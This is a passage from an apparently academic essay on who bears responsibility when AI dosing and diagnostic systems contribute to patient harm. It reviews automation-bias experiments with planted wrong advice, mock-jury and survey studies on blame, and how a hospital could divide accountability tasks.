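Electronic records leave out the fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath, so the system may wrongly recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. It may also treat a wildly abnormal blood result as accurate when a clinician might ignore it as a probable laboratory mistake. Because its recommendations are based only on the patient's present state, the system could also recommend a sudden change in a vasopressor dose, against usual practice.

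A clinician at the bedside could catch all of these errors. They show that she doesn't control the advice, but she still controls the treatment. Habli and colleagues reply that she must either take the time to form her own opinion, so that the system adds little, or accept the advice blindly, which further weakens her control and knowledge.

The dilemma is less severe in variant A of the blood thinner case because the doctor has a third option. She can glance at the kidney result without working out the whole dose herself. In variant B she has no such quick check. She would have to reassess the patient from the beginning, and she has no particular reason to do so for this patient. In variant C she would have to reassess every patient on the list.

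AI advice can also influence a doctor before she makes any choice. In *Not someone, but something*, Beger (2025) describes a "soft delegation" in which an AI system directs clinicians' attention and narrows the options they consider. He adds that deferring to the system may be easiest under time pressure. A doctor who sees a proposed dose first may only check whether it looks wrong, instead of working out what the patient needs.

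Variant C is a particular problem for the shared-accountability view. If the doctor can check so few orders that she and the system no longer act jointly, neither has a share of the accountability. The responsibility gap would then return in the cases where the machine has the most influence.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In variant A, the doctor's control depends on whether she could realistically have noticed the error. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows the output is wrong, makes her less likely to notice it. Researchers measure this bias by giving clinicians advice that contains errors.

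Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of this kind with a language model, planned in *Trust or Verify?* and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose recommendations were unaltered. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

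About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, although nobody had to. The scores seem to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably larger than the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another study, of 223 health professionals, wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what they achieved unaided.

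A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have reached the same answer independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on a language model displayed possible diagnoses during some consultations and ran in the background, hidden from the doctors, during the others. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of the consultations where they could see it and in 38.8 per cent of those where they could not.

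The difference was not statistically significant. As the second figure shows, doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without having seen its suggestion, presumably because the cases were misleading. An inquiry therefore cannot infer that a wrong proposal caused a doctor's error just because she agreed with it. On the whole, the assistant helped. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it.

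One possible remedy is to let doctors check the sources behind the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries and a system called CORA, which searches medical literature and cites what it finds. The doctors answered each question unaided, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

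When the doctors had been right and CORA was wrong, their reading of the sources made a large difference to whether they kept their answer. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. But the doctors who gave up a right answer had looked at the evidence, as a careful doctor should, and it misled them.

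The screen can also make doctors more wary. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. A doctor's ability to resist a bad recommendation therefore depends partly on what the hospital or the developer chooses to show her.

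Only one of these experiments resembles variant C. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors saw recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors for six patients, supposedly from an AI system but actually written by the researchers, with dangerous doses for two of the patients. They had to say whether they would stop each dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe doses, or 92 per cent counting requests for a senior opinion.

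That is a good result, but the doctors had just examined each patient and chosen a dose themselves, and the unsafe doses were extreme. The doctor in variant C has not examined most of the patients on her list or chosen doses for them, and the dose is only moderately wrong. If doctors let through about one unsafe dose in six under such favourable conditions, the power to cancel orders remotely is weak evidence of control.

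Experience helps, though not reliably. Senior doctors in the simulation stopped 83 per cent of unsafe doses and junior doctors 79 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists classified the following proportions of mammograms correctly.

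| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If most competent doctors would miss an error under the same conditions, it is harder to say that one of them fell short of the care she owed. A common mistake can still be a doctor's fault. Many doctors forget to wash their hands, and they are at fault because they could do it simply by deciding to. Catching an AI's errors seems to take more than a decision, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output and the errors still lowered their scores. Relying on such a system isn't unreasonable in general, either. LUMS, the university where Qazi works, reports that in another trial, with 58 doctors, those using GPT-4o scored 71 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 43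 per cent for those using conventional resources.

### From simulated cases to wards

Experiments with written cases are a poor guide to how often doctors on a ward would miss an error. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the altered set were wrong. Errors that frequent may make doctors suspicious, whereas a system that fails once in several hundred orders gives them little reason to check. A written case also presents the relevant facts together, without interruptions, and a wrong answer harms no patient. Festor and colleagues used a more realistic setting, but they put no time pressure on the doctors and asked for only one decision about each patient.

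Other features of a ward could make errors less harmful. A pharmacist may query the dose, a nurse may notice bruising, and the next blood test may reveal the problem before the patient bleeds. Doctors who use a system for months can learn its weaknesses, though they can also get out of the habit of checking it. Colleagues could also make errors more likely. In the simulated ward, the nurse tried to talk each doctor out of their decision about one unsafe dose, and two doctors, both junior, gave in and let the dose through.

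Evidence from real clinics is limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance and found little difference between them. That counts against the fear that doctors simply copy what a chatbot gives them. But the comparison did not separately examine cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for blame.

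The experiments are better evidence about which conditions reduce a doctor's control. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. This fits the difference between variants A and B, and it means doctors are most likely to defer when it is most dangerous to do so.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose the doctor in variant A does notice the falling kidney function and thinks the proposed dose is too high. If she follows the system and the patient bleeds, people can ask why she ignored her own judgement. If she gives a lower dose and the patient develops a clot, they can ask why she ignored a system with a better record than hers. Either criticism could be fair, depending on what she knew.

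Doctors sometimes reject good advice, and in the simulated intensive care ward they would have stopped 29 per cent of the safe doses. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalist physicians write plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the model. Adding these would have raised the doctors' scores above the model's. Some of the omissions may have been oversights rather than decisions to override the model, but they could still harm a patient.

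Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a case very similar to the blood thinner case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the experienced Dr. Parker would give no drug and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines do not settle which treatment is right. Pozzi and colleagues consider three ways of resolving such a disagreement and find them all too crude as general rules.

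Some philosophers think Dr. Parker should defer to the system because it has processed far more cases. Pozzi and colleagues object that good average performance does not make the system an authority on this patient. Dr. Parker has heard the patient's worries about blood thinners and can see that the patient is stable, but the system has neither piece of information.

Many laws and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, require that a human be able to overrule the system. They generally do not specify when to do so, which leaves Dr. Parker with little guidance on using this power. If she overruled the system whenever she disagreed with it, the hospital would lose the benefit of having it.

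The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a second physician should step in whenever the first disagrees with the AI system. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the decision, which they think a physician and an AI system cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and that the second physician might suggest yet another treatment.

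They also point out that the proposal treats agreement as safe. A doctor and a system can both be wrong, and their agreement then makes the doctor more confident, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation". This weakness is serious in the blood thinner case because the doctor signed the order in variants A and B, so no disagreement was recorded and no second physician would have been called.

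Pozzi and colleagues recommend first asking what the disagreement is about. The doctor and the system may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or rank the dangers of a bleed and a clot differently. The last is a difference in values, so the patient's priorities matter. Dr. Parker could also let the recommendation change her plan without adopting it, for example by prescribing a short course of the drug. Because no single rule suits all these cases, Pozzi and colleagues advise against a standard protocol.

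An experiment supports the idea that doctors can improve on bad advice by adapting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases and tested an AI system that performed well on average but badly on cases like these. Doctors who saw the system's single recommended treatment chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so 31.8 per cent of the time. Unaided doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for doctors who saw the recommendation.

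Doctors who saw the system's recommendation chose that exact treatment more often than unaided doctors did, whether it was good or bad. But when it was bad, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, with slightly more or less fluid or vasopressor, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation probably led doctors to reconsider the patient. Lists of options to consider or avoid, which were meant to leave doctors more freedom, did not produce the same benefit.

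Adapting the advice is not always safe, however. A dose halfway between the system's and the doctor's could still be too high for the woman in variant A. The doctor could also be blamed for trusting the system too much if the patient bleeds, or too little if she has a clot. Without a protocol, the doctor has no rule to cite in her defence. The patient can reasonably expect her to look at the evidence, consider why the system might differ, and be able to explain her choice. In variant B she cannot do even that, because the dose looks right to her and she has no disagreement to examine.

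### Blame for the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply this worry to medicine. They fear that clinicians will absorb liability as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. The clinician usually receives a finished recommendation to accept or replace, which reduces her to a "sense-check" on the machine. In its guidance, the National Health Service in England nevertheless requires that a professional make the final decision, and warns that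 she may be legally accountable for it. Yet she may not know, for example, that a system recommending insulin is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

Porter and colleagues give a driver who has to take over instantly as an example of an impossible role. Lawton and colleagues report that real drivers have been put in this position. In many collisions involving Teslas, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. Variant C would be just as bad if an order appeared on the doctor's list only when a nurse was already giving the drug.

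Clinicians can suffer psychological as well as legal harm. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in a patient's injury often feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress or take their own lives. Many cope by learning from the mistake, but if nobody can explain why the AI system erred, the only lesson they can draw may be to stop using it.

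The worry does not apply equally to all three variants. In variant A, blaming the doctor is not obviously unfair, though a badly designed screen or an impossible workload would weaken the case against her. In variant B, she fits Elish's description well. Researchers have also used surveys and mock juries to study whether people actually blame the nearest clinician.

Giving the dosing system a share of the blame would take some of it off the doctor, but would not by itself resolve the worry about crumple zones. In variant B, blaming the doctor protects the people at the hospital or the developer who left the result off the screen. If the blame moved from her to the system and stopped there, the system would become the crumple zone and those people would still be protected.

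### Whether trusting a machine is like trusting a colleague

A possible reply is that clinicians have always taken responsibility for decisions that rest on things they cannot fully check. A doctor acts on laboratory results without visiting the laboratory, and on a radiologist's report without reading the scan. Lawton and colleagues themselves mention software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and clinicians cannot easily inspect how that software works. If clinicians can answer for decisions based on these sources, the opacity of newer AI should not by itself excuse them from answering for decisions based on its advice.

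The reply is right about opacity, but it only supports holding doctors responsible for relying on others sensibly, not for every error others make. When a technician mislabels a blood sample, people would blame the doctor who acts on the result if it made no sense for her patient and she failed to repeat the test. If the result looked plausible, they would hold the laboratory responsible instead.

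Unlike a tool, a radiologist knows that he may have to defend his report, and the doctor can ask him how sure he is. She can also question a conversational model, but a persuasive reply is only useful if persuasive replies tend to be right. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends evaluating persuasiveness and correctness separately, and the doctors who trusted CORA's sources show why. Experience with a colleague or an old machine also teaches a doctor what mistakes to expect. Beger points out that AI models can change without notice when their developers update them, so what a doctor learned about a model last year may no longer hold.

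In variant A the comparison supports holding the doctor responsible, because she had evidence against the proposal and could have used it. In variant B she is like the doctor with the mislabelled sample and a plausible result. In variant C she is most like a consultant who answers for orders a trainee writes overnight. Consultants accept this responsibility, but they can judge what each trainee is ready to do alone, and a good trainee calls when unsure. In the simulated ward, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for senior doctors. A dosing system requests help only if its developer built it to, and the supervising doctor may have had no say in that or in which orders the system may place without her.

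## How patients, jurors and clinicians divide the blame

Part of Elish's worry about moral crumple zones is that when a machine and a person fail together, people will blame the person. Researchers test such predictions by describing an accident to volunteers and asking who was responsible. The same method could show whether people already assign some of the blame to the machine, but most questionnaires in medical studies don't allow that answer.

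### Experiments that let people blame the machine

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) gave 746 online participants a story about a driver with an AI assistant who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The versions varied in whether the assistant communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, whether it was active, and whether the story ended in a crash. Each participant read one version and rated the responsibility of the driver and of the assistant on separate scales from −100 to 100.

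After a crash, people rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on average when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant's 47 points higher. When there was no crash, they rated the driver's 43 points lower and the assistant's 137 points higher. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, so people do not seem to hold it responsible merely because it talks like a person.

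Another 194 participants read the crash story with a warning system that contained no AI. The system's rating did not rise when it was active and, if anything, fell slightly. This is good evidence that people treat a machine differently once they think of it as intelligent.

However, participants gave the AI assistant only a small share of the responsibility for the crash. Even when it was active, they rated it 68 points below the driver. The driver's own rating had dropped 28 points from at most 100, so the assistant's average was at most about 4, close to the midpoint of the scale. As a group, participants did not clearly agree that the assistant was responsible for the crash, but were much less sure that it wasn't. When there was no crash, they rated it about as responsible as the driver.

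Longin and colleagues mention two possible reasons for this difference. People may generally give advisers more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, or they may apply a stricter standard of agency when someone has been harmed. If the second is right, people will be most reluctant to give the dosing system a share of the blame in cases like the bleed, the very cases the shared-accountability view is meant for.

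Participants also described the assistant as a tool, even though they rated it as more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues call this a strong dissonance and recommend repeating the experiment in healthcare. In the medical experiments from 2025 and 2026 described below, participants judged only doctors, hospitals and companies, so the results can't show whether people would give a clinical AI system a share of the blame.

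### Mock jurors

The radiology researcher Michael Bernstein led an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits and decided whether a radiologist was liable. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. In the brain bleed case, the jurors' verdicts depended heavily on what they read about the AI.

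| What jurors read about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, with figures on how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist was blamed less when the AI also missed the bleed, but only by about six points. The simpler explanation for this drop is that a bleed the AI missed was probably hard to see, while one it found is perhaps one a careful radiologist should have found too. A defender of shared accountability might say instead that some of the blame moved to the AI. But a second radiologist who looked at the same scan a day later would provide the same kind of evidence about how hard the bleed was to see, and nobody would partly blame him for the first one's mistake.

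Bernstein's group followed this up with a study of 282 mock jurors, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports. This time, whenever AI was used, it flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the patient then received the clot-dissolving drug t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient. When he read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9 per cent did, close to the 56.3 per cent for a case without AI. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors were presumably responding to how carefully he had worked.

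Both experiments concern a doctor who missed something, whereas the doctor in the blood thinner case accepted a bad dose. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that case in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They told 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide such cases, whereas American courts leave the decision to lay juries.

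Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The average ratings were as follows.

| Dose the patient received | AI's recommendation | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
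| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American adults and German physicians found the decision to give a nonstandard dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The German public did not. A doctor who chooses an unusual treatment on an AI system's advice may therefore get some protection from having followed it. That might help the doctor in variant A, although she overlooked a warning sign, whereas the chemotherapy case involved a choice between two doses.

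Participants rated only the doctor's decision, so the protection does not imply that anyone blamed the AI. Participants may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what a careful doctor would do, much as they might take a line in a medical textbook.

### An AI that prescribes by itself

Variant C has begun to resemble real practice, since an AI agent already processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs in a Utah pilot programme. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians authorised to prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, who would be responsible if such a system harmed someone. In each of four scenarios, an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. The agent's confidence in its choice was either low or high. In two scenarios, the agent neither communicated its confidence nor asked for a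 review. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why.

Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient. They did not rate the AI agent. In all four scenarios, the three organisations had a higher average rating than the two individuals. But the patient always received the lowest rating, despite having consented to the use of AI, and this lowered the individuals' average. The comparison therefore does not show that respondents held the clinician less responsible than the company. The gap between organisations and individuals was narrowest when the agent was uncertain and had requested a review, and the clinician had approved its choice.

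The agent's confidence made a small difference. Without a review, respondents rated the company 0.29 points higher when the agent had been confident than when it had been unsure. With a review, they rated the clinician 0.16 points lower when the agent had been confident. These findings are exploratory, but they resemble how people judge one another, since a colleague who was certain and wrong usually gets more blame than one who admitted doubts. Respondents could blame only the company for the agent's overconfidence. A sixth row for the agent would have helped show whether they thought the company deserved that blame or were blaming it in place of the agent.

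Most of the respondents worked in a single university hospital system. They strongly opposed autonomous prescribing, and no more than 5 per cent supported it for new prescriptions. Their ratings of the company may partly reflect that opposition and an understandable wish not to be held liable for other people's mistakes. One respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

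The public also seems ready to blame organisations. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science reports two studies, led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, in which people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain or consider legal action when an adverse event involved AI than when it involved only a physician. The reaction was weaker if the physician had actively worked with the AI.

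In another study by Choi, Kim and colleagues, summarised in UCSF's *CODEX Digest* (2026), 652 American and British adults read about a delayed diagnosis. They assigned less responsibility when AI had acted alone than when physicians were involved. Explaining how the AI reached its conclusion did little to change their views of the physicians' accountability. The two results are compatible if people blame a hospital for relying on AI but have no doctor to blame when the AI acts alone.

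### What people say in interviews

Interviews do not have to offer a fixed list of answers, so participants can name the machine as responsible. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 heart specialists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about a system that uses health records to rule out narrowed heart arteries. Ten specialists and 11 patients thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. Four patients wanted the clinician to answer for how the system was used and the developer for its output. One patient held the developer fully responsible, and one thought the system itself should be responsible.

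None of the reported answers describes the clinician and the system as sharing responsibility. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a conversational model, so patients might answer differently now.

One of the heart specialists said a clinician would stop being responsible if the hospital strictly required one treatment for scores above six and another for scores below six, because the clinician would have no choice. This is the control condition, and it supports the doubts about blaming the supervising doctor in variant C when she has too many orders to check.

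The German health workers in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* also expected to stay responsible, but the physicians spoke mainly of answering for bad outcomes and the nurses of having to notice and correct the system's mistakes. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by an AI "isn't going to talk to the AI about it" and would come to the staff. This is a stronger reason to expect that staff will be the ones explaining what happened than to think they deserve the blame.

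Patients in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible. The physicians accepted this but were uneasy about answering for tools whose design they do not control. One wished developers would share the responsibility but thought this unlikely. A respondent to the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* thought it unfair to blame a professional for an AI that works completely independently, "almost like another HCP" (healthcare professional).

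According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, surveys find that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. The American prescribers fit this pattern better than the Dutch heart specialists. The difference may arise because the Dutch specialists were discussing a tool that left the decision to them, whereas the Americans were asked to imagine an AI agent that made it. Self-interest is a less likely explanation, since both groups would gain from shifting the blame.

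### Whether a share for the machine lets people off

Many people object that if an AI system officially bears part of the blame, the humans involved will escape some of theirs and take less care. A patient in the Dutch study wanted doctors to be ultimately responsible so that they "stay alert". Patients interviewed for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* saw shifting responsibility to AI as dangerous because a doctor might be tempted to follow the app without looking through everything again.

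The driving experiment gives this objection some support, because the driver's rating after a crash fell by 28 points when the AI assistant was active. But it also fell by 17 points when the warning system contained no AI, even though participants gave that system no extra responsibility. The margins of error overlap, since the fall was probably between 17 and 38 points with AI and between 6 and 29 without it. Longin and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only with AI, but this does not show that the two falls differ in size. Much of the fall with AI may have come from having a warning system of any kind.

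A common reply to the objection is that blame, like Chockler and Halpern's scores, need not add up to a fixed sum. Longin's participants did not divide a fixed amount. After a crash, the assistant gained 19 points more than the driver lost, and without a crash it gained 94 points more than the driver lost. Likewise, learning about a hospital's staffing can make a patient's family angrier with the hospital without improving their opinion of the doctor.

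The driver's blame did fall, although the reply shows that it did not have to. Whether that is a problem depends on why it fell. In variant B, the doctor deserves less blame because the kidney result never reached her, whoever else is at fault. In variant A, it would be a mistake to blame her less merely because the system also received a share of the blame. To find out whether people make this mistake, researchers could give two groups the same case and tell only one group that the AI system bears part of the responsibility. None of the experiments described here did that.

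In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 licensed physicians diagnose ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, a physician made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change the diagnosis if the two disagreed. Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. They told one group that the physician bore full responsibility and another that responsibility was shared equally. A third group, called "dynamic", received reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed. The control group received no instruction about responsibility.

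| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Physicians who were told that they shared responsibility equally did worst. They were less accurate than the control group, which could be due to chance, but the mismatch between their confidence and their accuracy almost certainly was not. The groups had been about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice, so the difference came from how they used it, as the objection predicts.

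Other results fit the objection less well. Physicians told that they were fully responsible were no more accurate than the control group. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups took less credit for the diagnoses and found the work less demanding. Yet the dynamic group performed best, so taking less credit evidently did not make those physicians careless. The timing of the reminders may have mattered more than the size of each party's share of responsibility.

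Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so they offer diluted responsibility only as a plausible explanation. Their instructions divided responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers, so the experiment tested only how humans share responsibility with one another. Giving the AI itself a share might have a different effect. Doctors might relax further if the AI held the other half, since it could not accuse them of leaving it all the work, or they might not take the AI's share seriously enough to change their behaviour.

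### From attitudes to norms

These studies are most useful for predicting how people will react. A radiologist who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong should expect less sympathy from a jury than one who had no AI, and reading the scan independently first would probably help. The American results of Tacconelli and colleagues match those of an earlier study by Tobia and colleagues, so at least that pattern has lasted a few years. But Bernstein warns, in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, that perceptions of AI are changing quickly. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with one another before reaching a verdict, and a real patient may sue the hospital and the developer as well.

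It is harder to tell what people mean when they call a machine responsible. Longin and colleagues asked separately about blame and causal influence and found the same pattern for both. Participants may have thought the assistant deserved blame, or they may not have distinguished blaming it from saying it helped cause the crash. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information, has a related problem, because its responsibility scores combine judgements that are not equivalent. Its three scenarios also changed the AI's function, the human's authority and the opportunities to intervene together, so nobody can tell which of these affected the answers.

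Even if a large majority blamed the dosing system for the bleed, that would not show that the system deserved blame. Champagne's tourist is not a spy, however many television viewers think he is. Attitudes matter more on Strawson's view, but his followers would look at what people think after reflection. Longin's participants called the assistant a tool but rated it more responsible when it was active, and some would presumably change one of these answers if asked to reconcile them. The Dutch patients and heart specialists had about an hour to explain their views, and only one of the 31 named the machine. If considered attitudes are evidence about who deserves blame, this small and rather old sample counts against the shared-accountability view.

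The widespread belief that the doctor is responsible calls for the same caution. Patients who want a physician to be responsible for every decision give hospitals a good reason to name one, but that does not make it fair to blame the doctor in variant B.

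## How a hospital could divide accountability

After the bleed, someone has to explain to the patient what happened, correct the cause, accept any sanction and repair the harm, even if nobody can say how much blame each party deserves. The hospital can assign these four tasks separately and ask how much of each an AI system could do.

| Task | What the AI system could do | What a human must do | Who that human is |
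|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened | Record its inputs and outputs; a conversational model could also draft a summary | Check the record, tell the patient what it means and answer her questions | The doctor for her own decision, the hospital for choosing the system, the developer for how it works |
| Correct the cause | Find other patients with the same pattern of results | Decide what to change, test the change and approve it | The developer for the system, the hospital for staffing, and either of them for the screen |
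| Accept sanction | Nothing | Respond to the findings and bear any penalty | Whoever fell short of a duty |
| Repair the harm | Watch for signs of another bleed | Apologise, treat the patient and help with her costs | The treating doctors and the hospital, with help from the developer if its product was at fault |

The AI system can contribute most to the explanation. In variant B, its log would show that it had received the latest kidney result, the fact the doctor lacked. A conversational model could turn the log into a readable account, but people would have to check it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that AI tools for reviewing safety events can produce poor recommendations because of inaccuracies, biases or limits in their training data. The patient may also want to know why the hospital trusted the system with someone whose kidneys were failing, and only the people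 who made that choice can tell her.

A hospital can start explaining what happened and helping the patient before anyone has decided who was at fault. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes Canadian guidelines under which health professionals should explain the circumstances to the patient, tell her what will happen next in the investigation, and offer practical and emotional support. The guidelines also allow hospitals to reimburse some expenses without admitting legal liability.

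The patient needs one person to turn to, even when several parties share responsibility. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers and health professionals mostly said that no single party could be responsible for an AI system. Most patients cared more about who would help them if a prediction was wrong or distressing. A hospital would fail the woman again if it made her wait for help while five parties worked out their shares of responsibility.

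### Sanction or maintenance

Hospitals can respond to an AI system's error by logging its actions more closely, retraining it, restricting it to low-risk patients or withdrawing it. Professional bodies can similarly require doctors to retrain, work under monitoring or leave the profession. A defender of shared accountability could say that the hospital is holding the system to account in the same way.

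*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* presents a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, that helps to test this claim. Under this definition, accountability also requires a forum, such as a court or a review panel, that can question the actor, demand a justification and pass judgement.

Logging gives the panel information but doesn't oblige the system to justify what it did. Retraining, restriction and withdrawal are consequences, but the system takes no part in the questioning that should come first. A conversational model comes closer to being accountable because the panel could question it about the dose. However, it would reply in the same way to anyone, whether or not they had the authority to ask.

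Another test is whether the hospital would take the same measures if nobody had been hurt. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose that hospitals restrict a system, suspend it or return it to an earlier version when its local performance falls outside set limits. They propose much the same responses to actual harm. If a routine check had revealed the fault in the dosing system before the woman bled, the hospital would have had the same reasons to retrain the system, just as hospitals respond to faulty equipment in the same way whether or not it has hurt anyone.

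The bleed does make a difference for the doctor, because she owes this patient an explanation that she would not owe anyone after making the same mistake in a simulation. But some measures against doctors are closer to maintenance. A regulator may stop a surgeon with failing eyesight from operating before he has harmed anyone, and few people would call that holding him to account.

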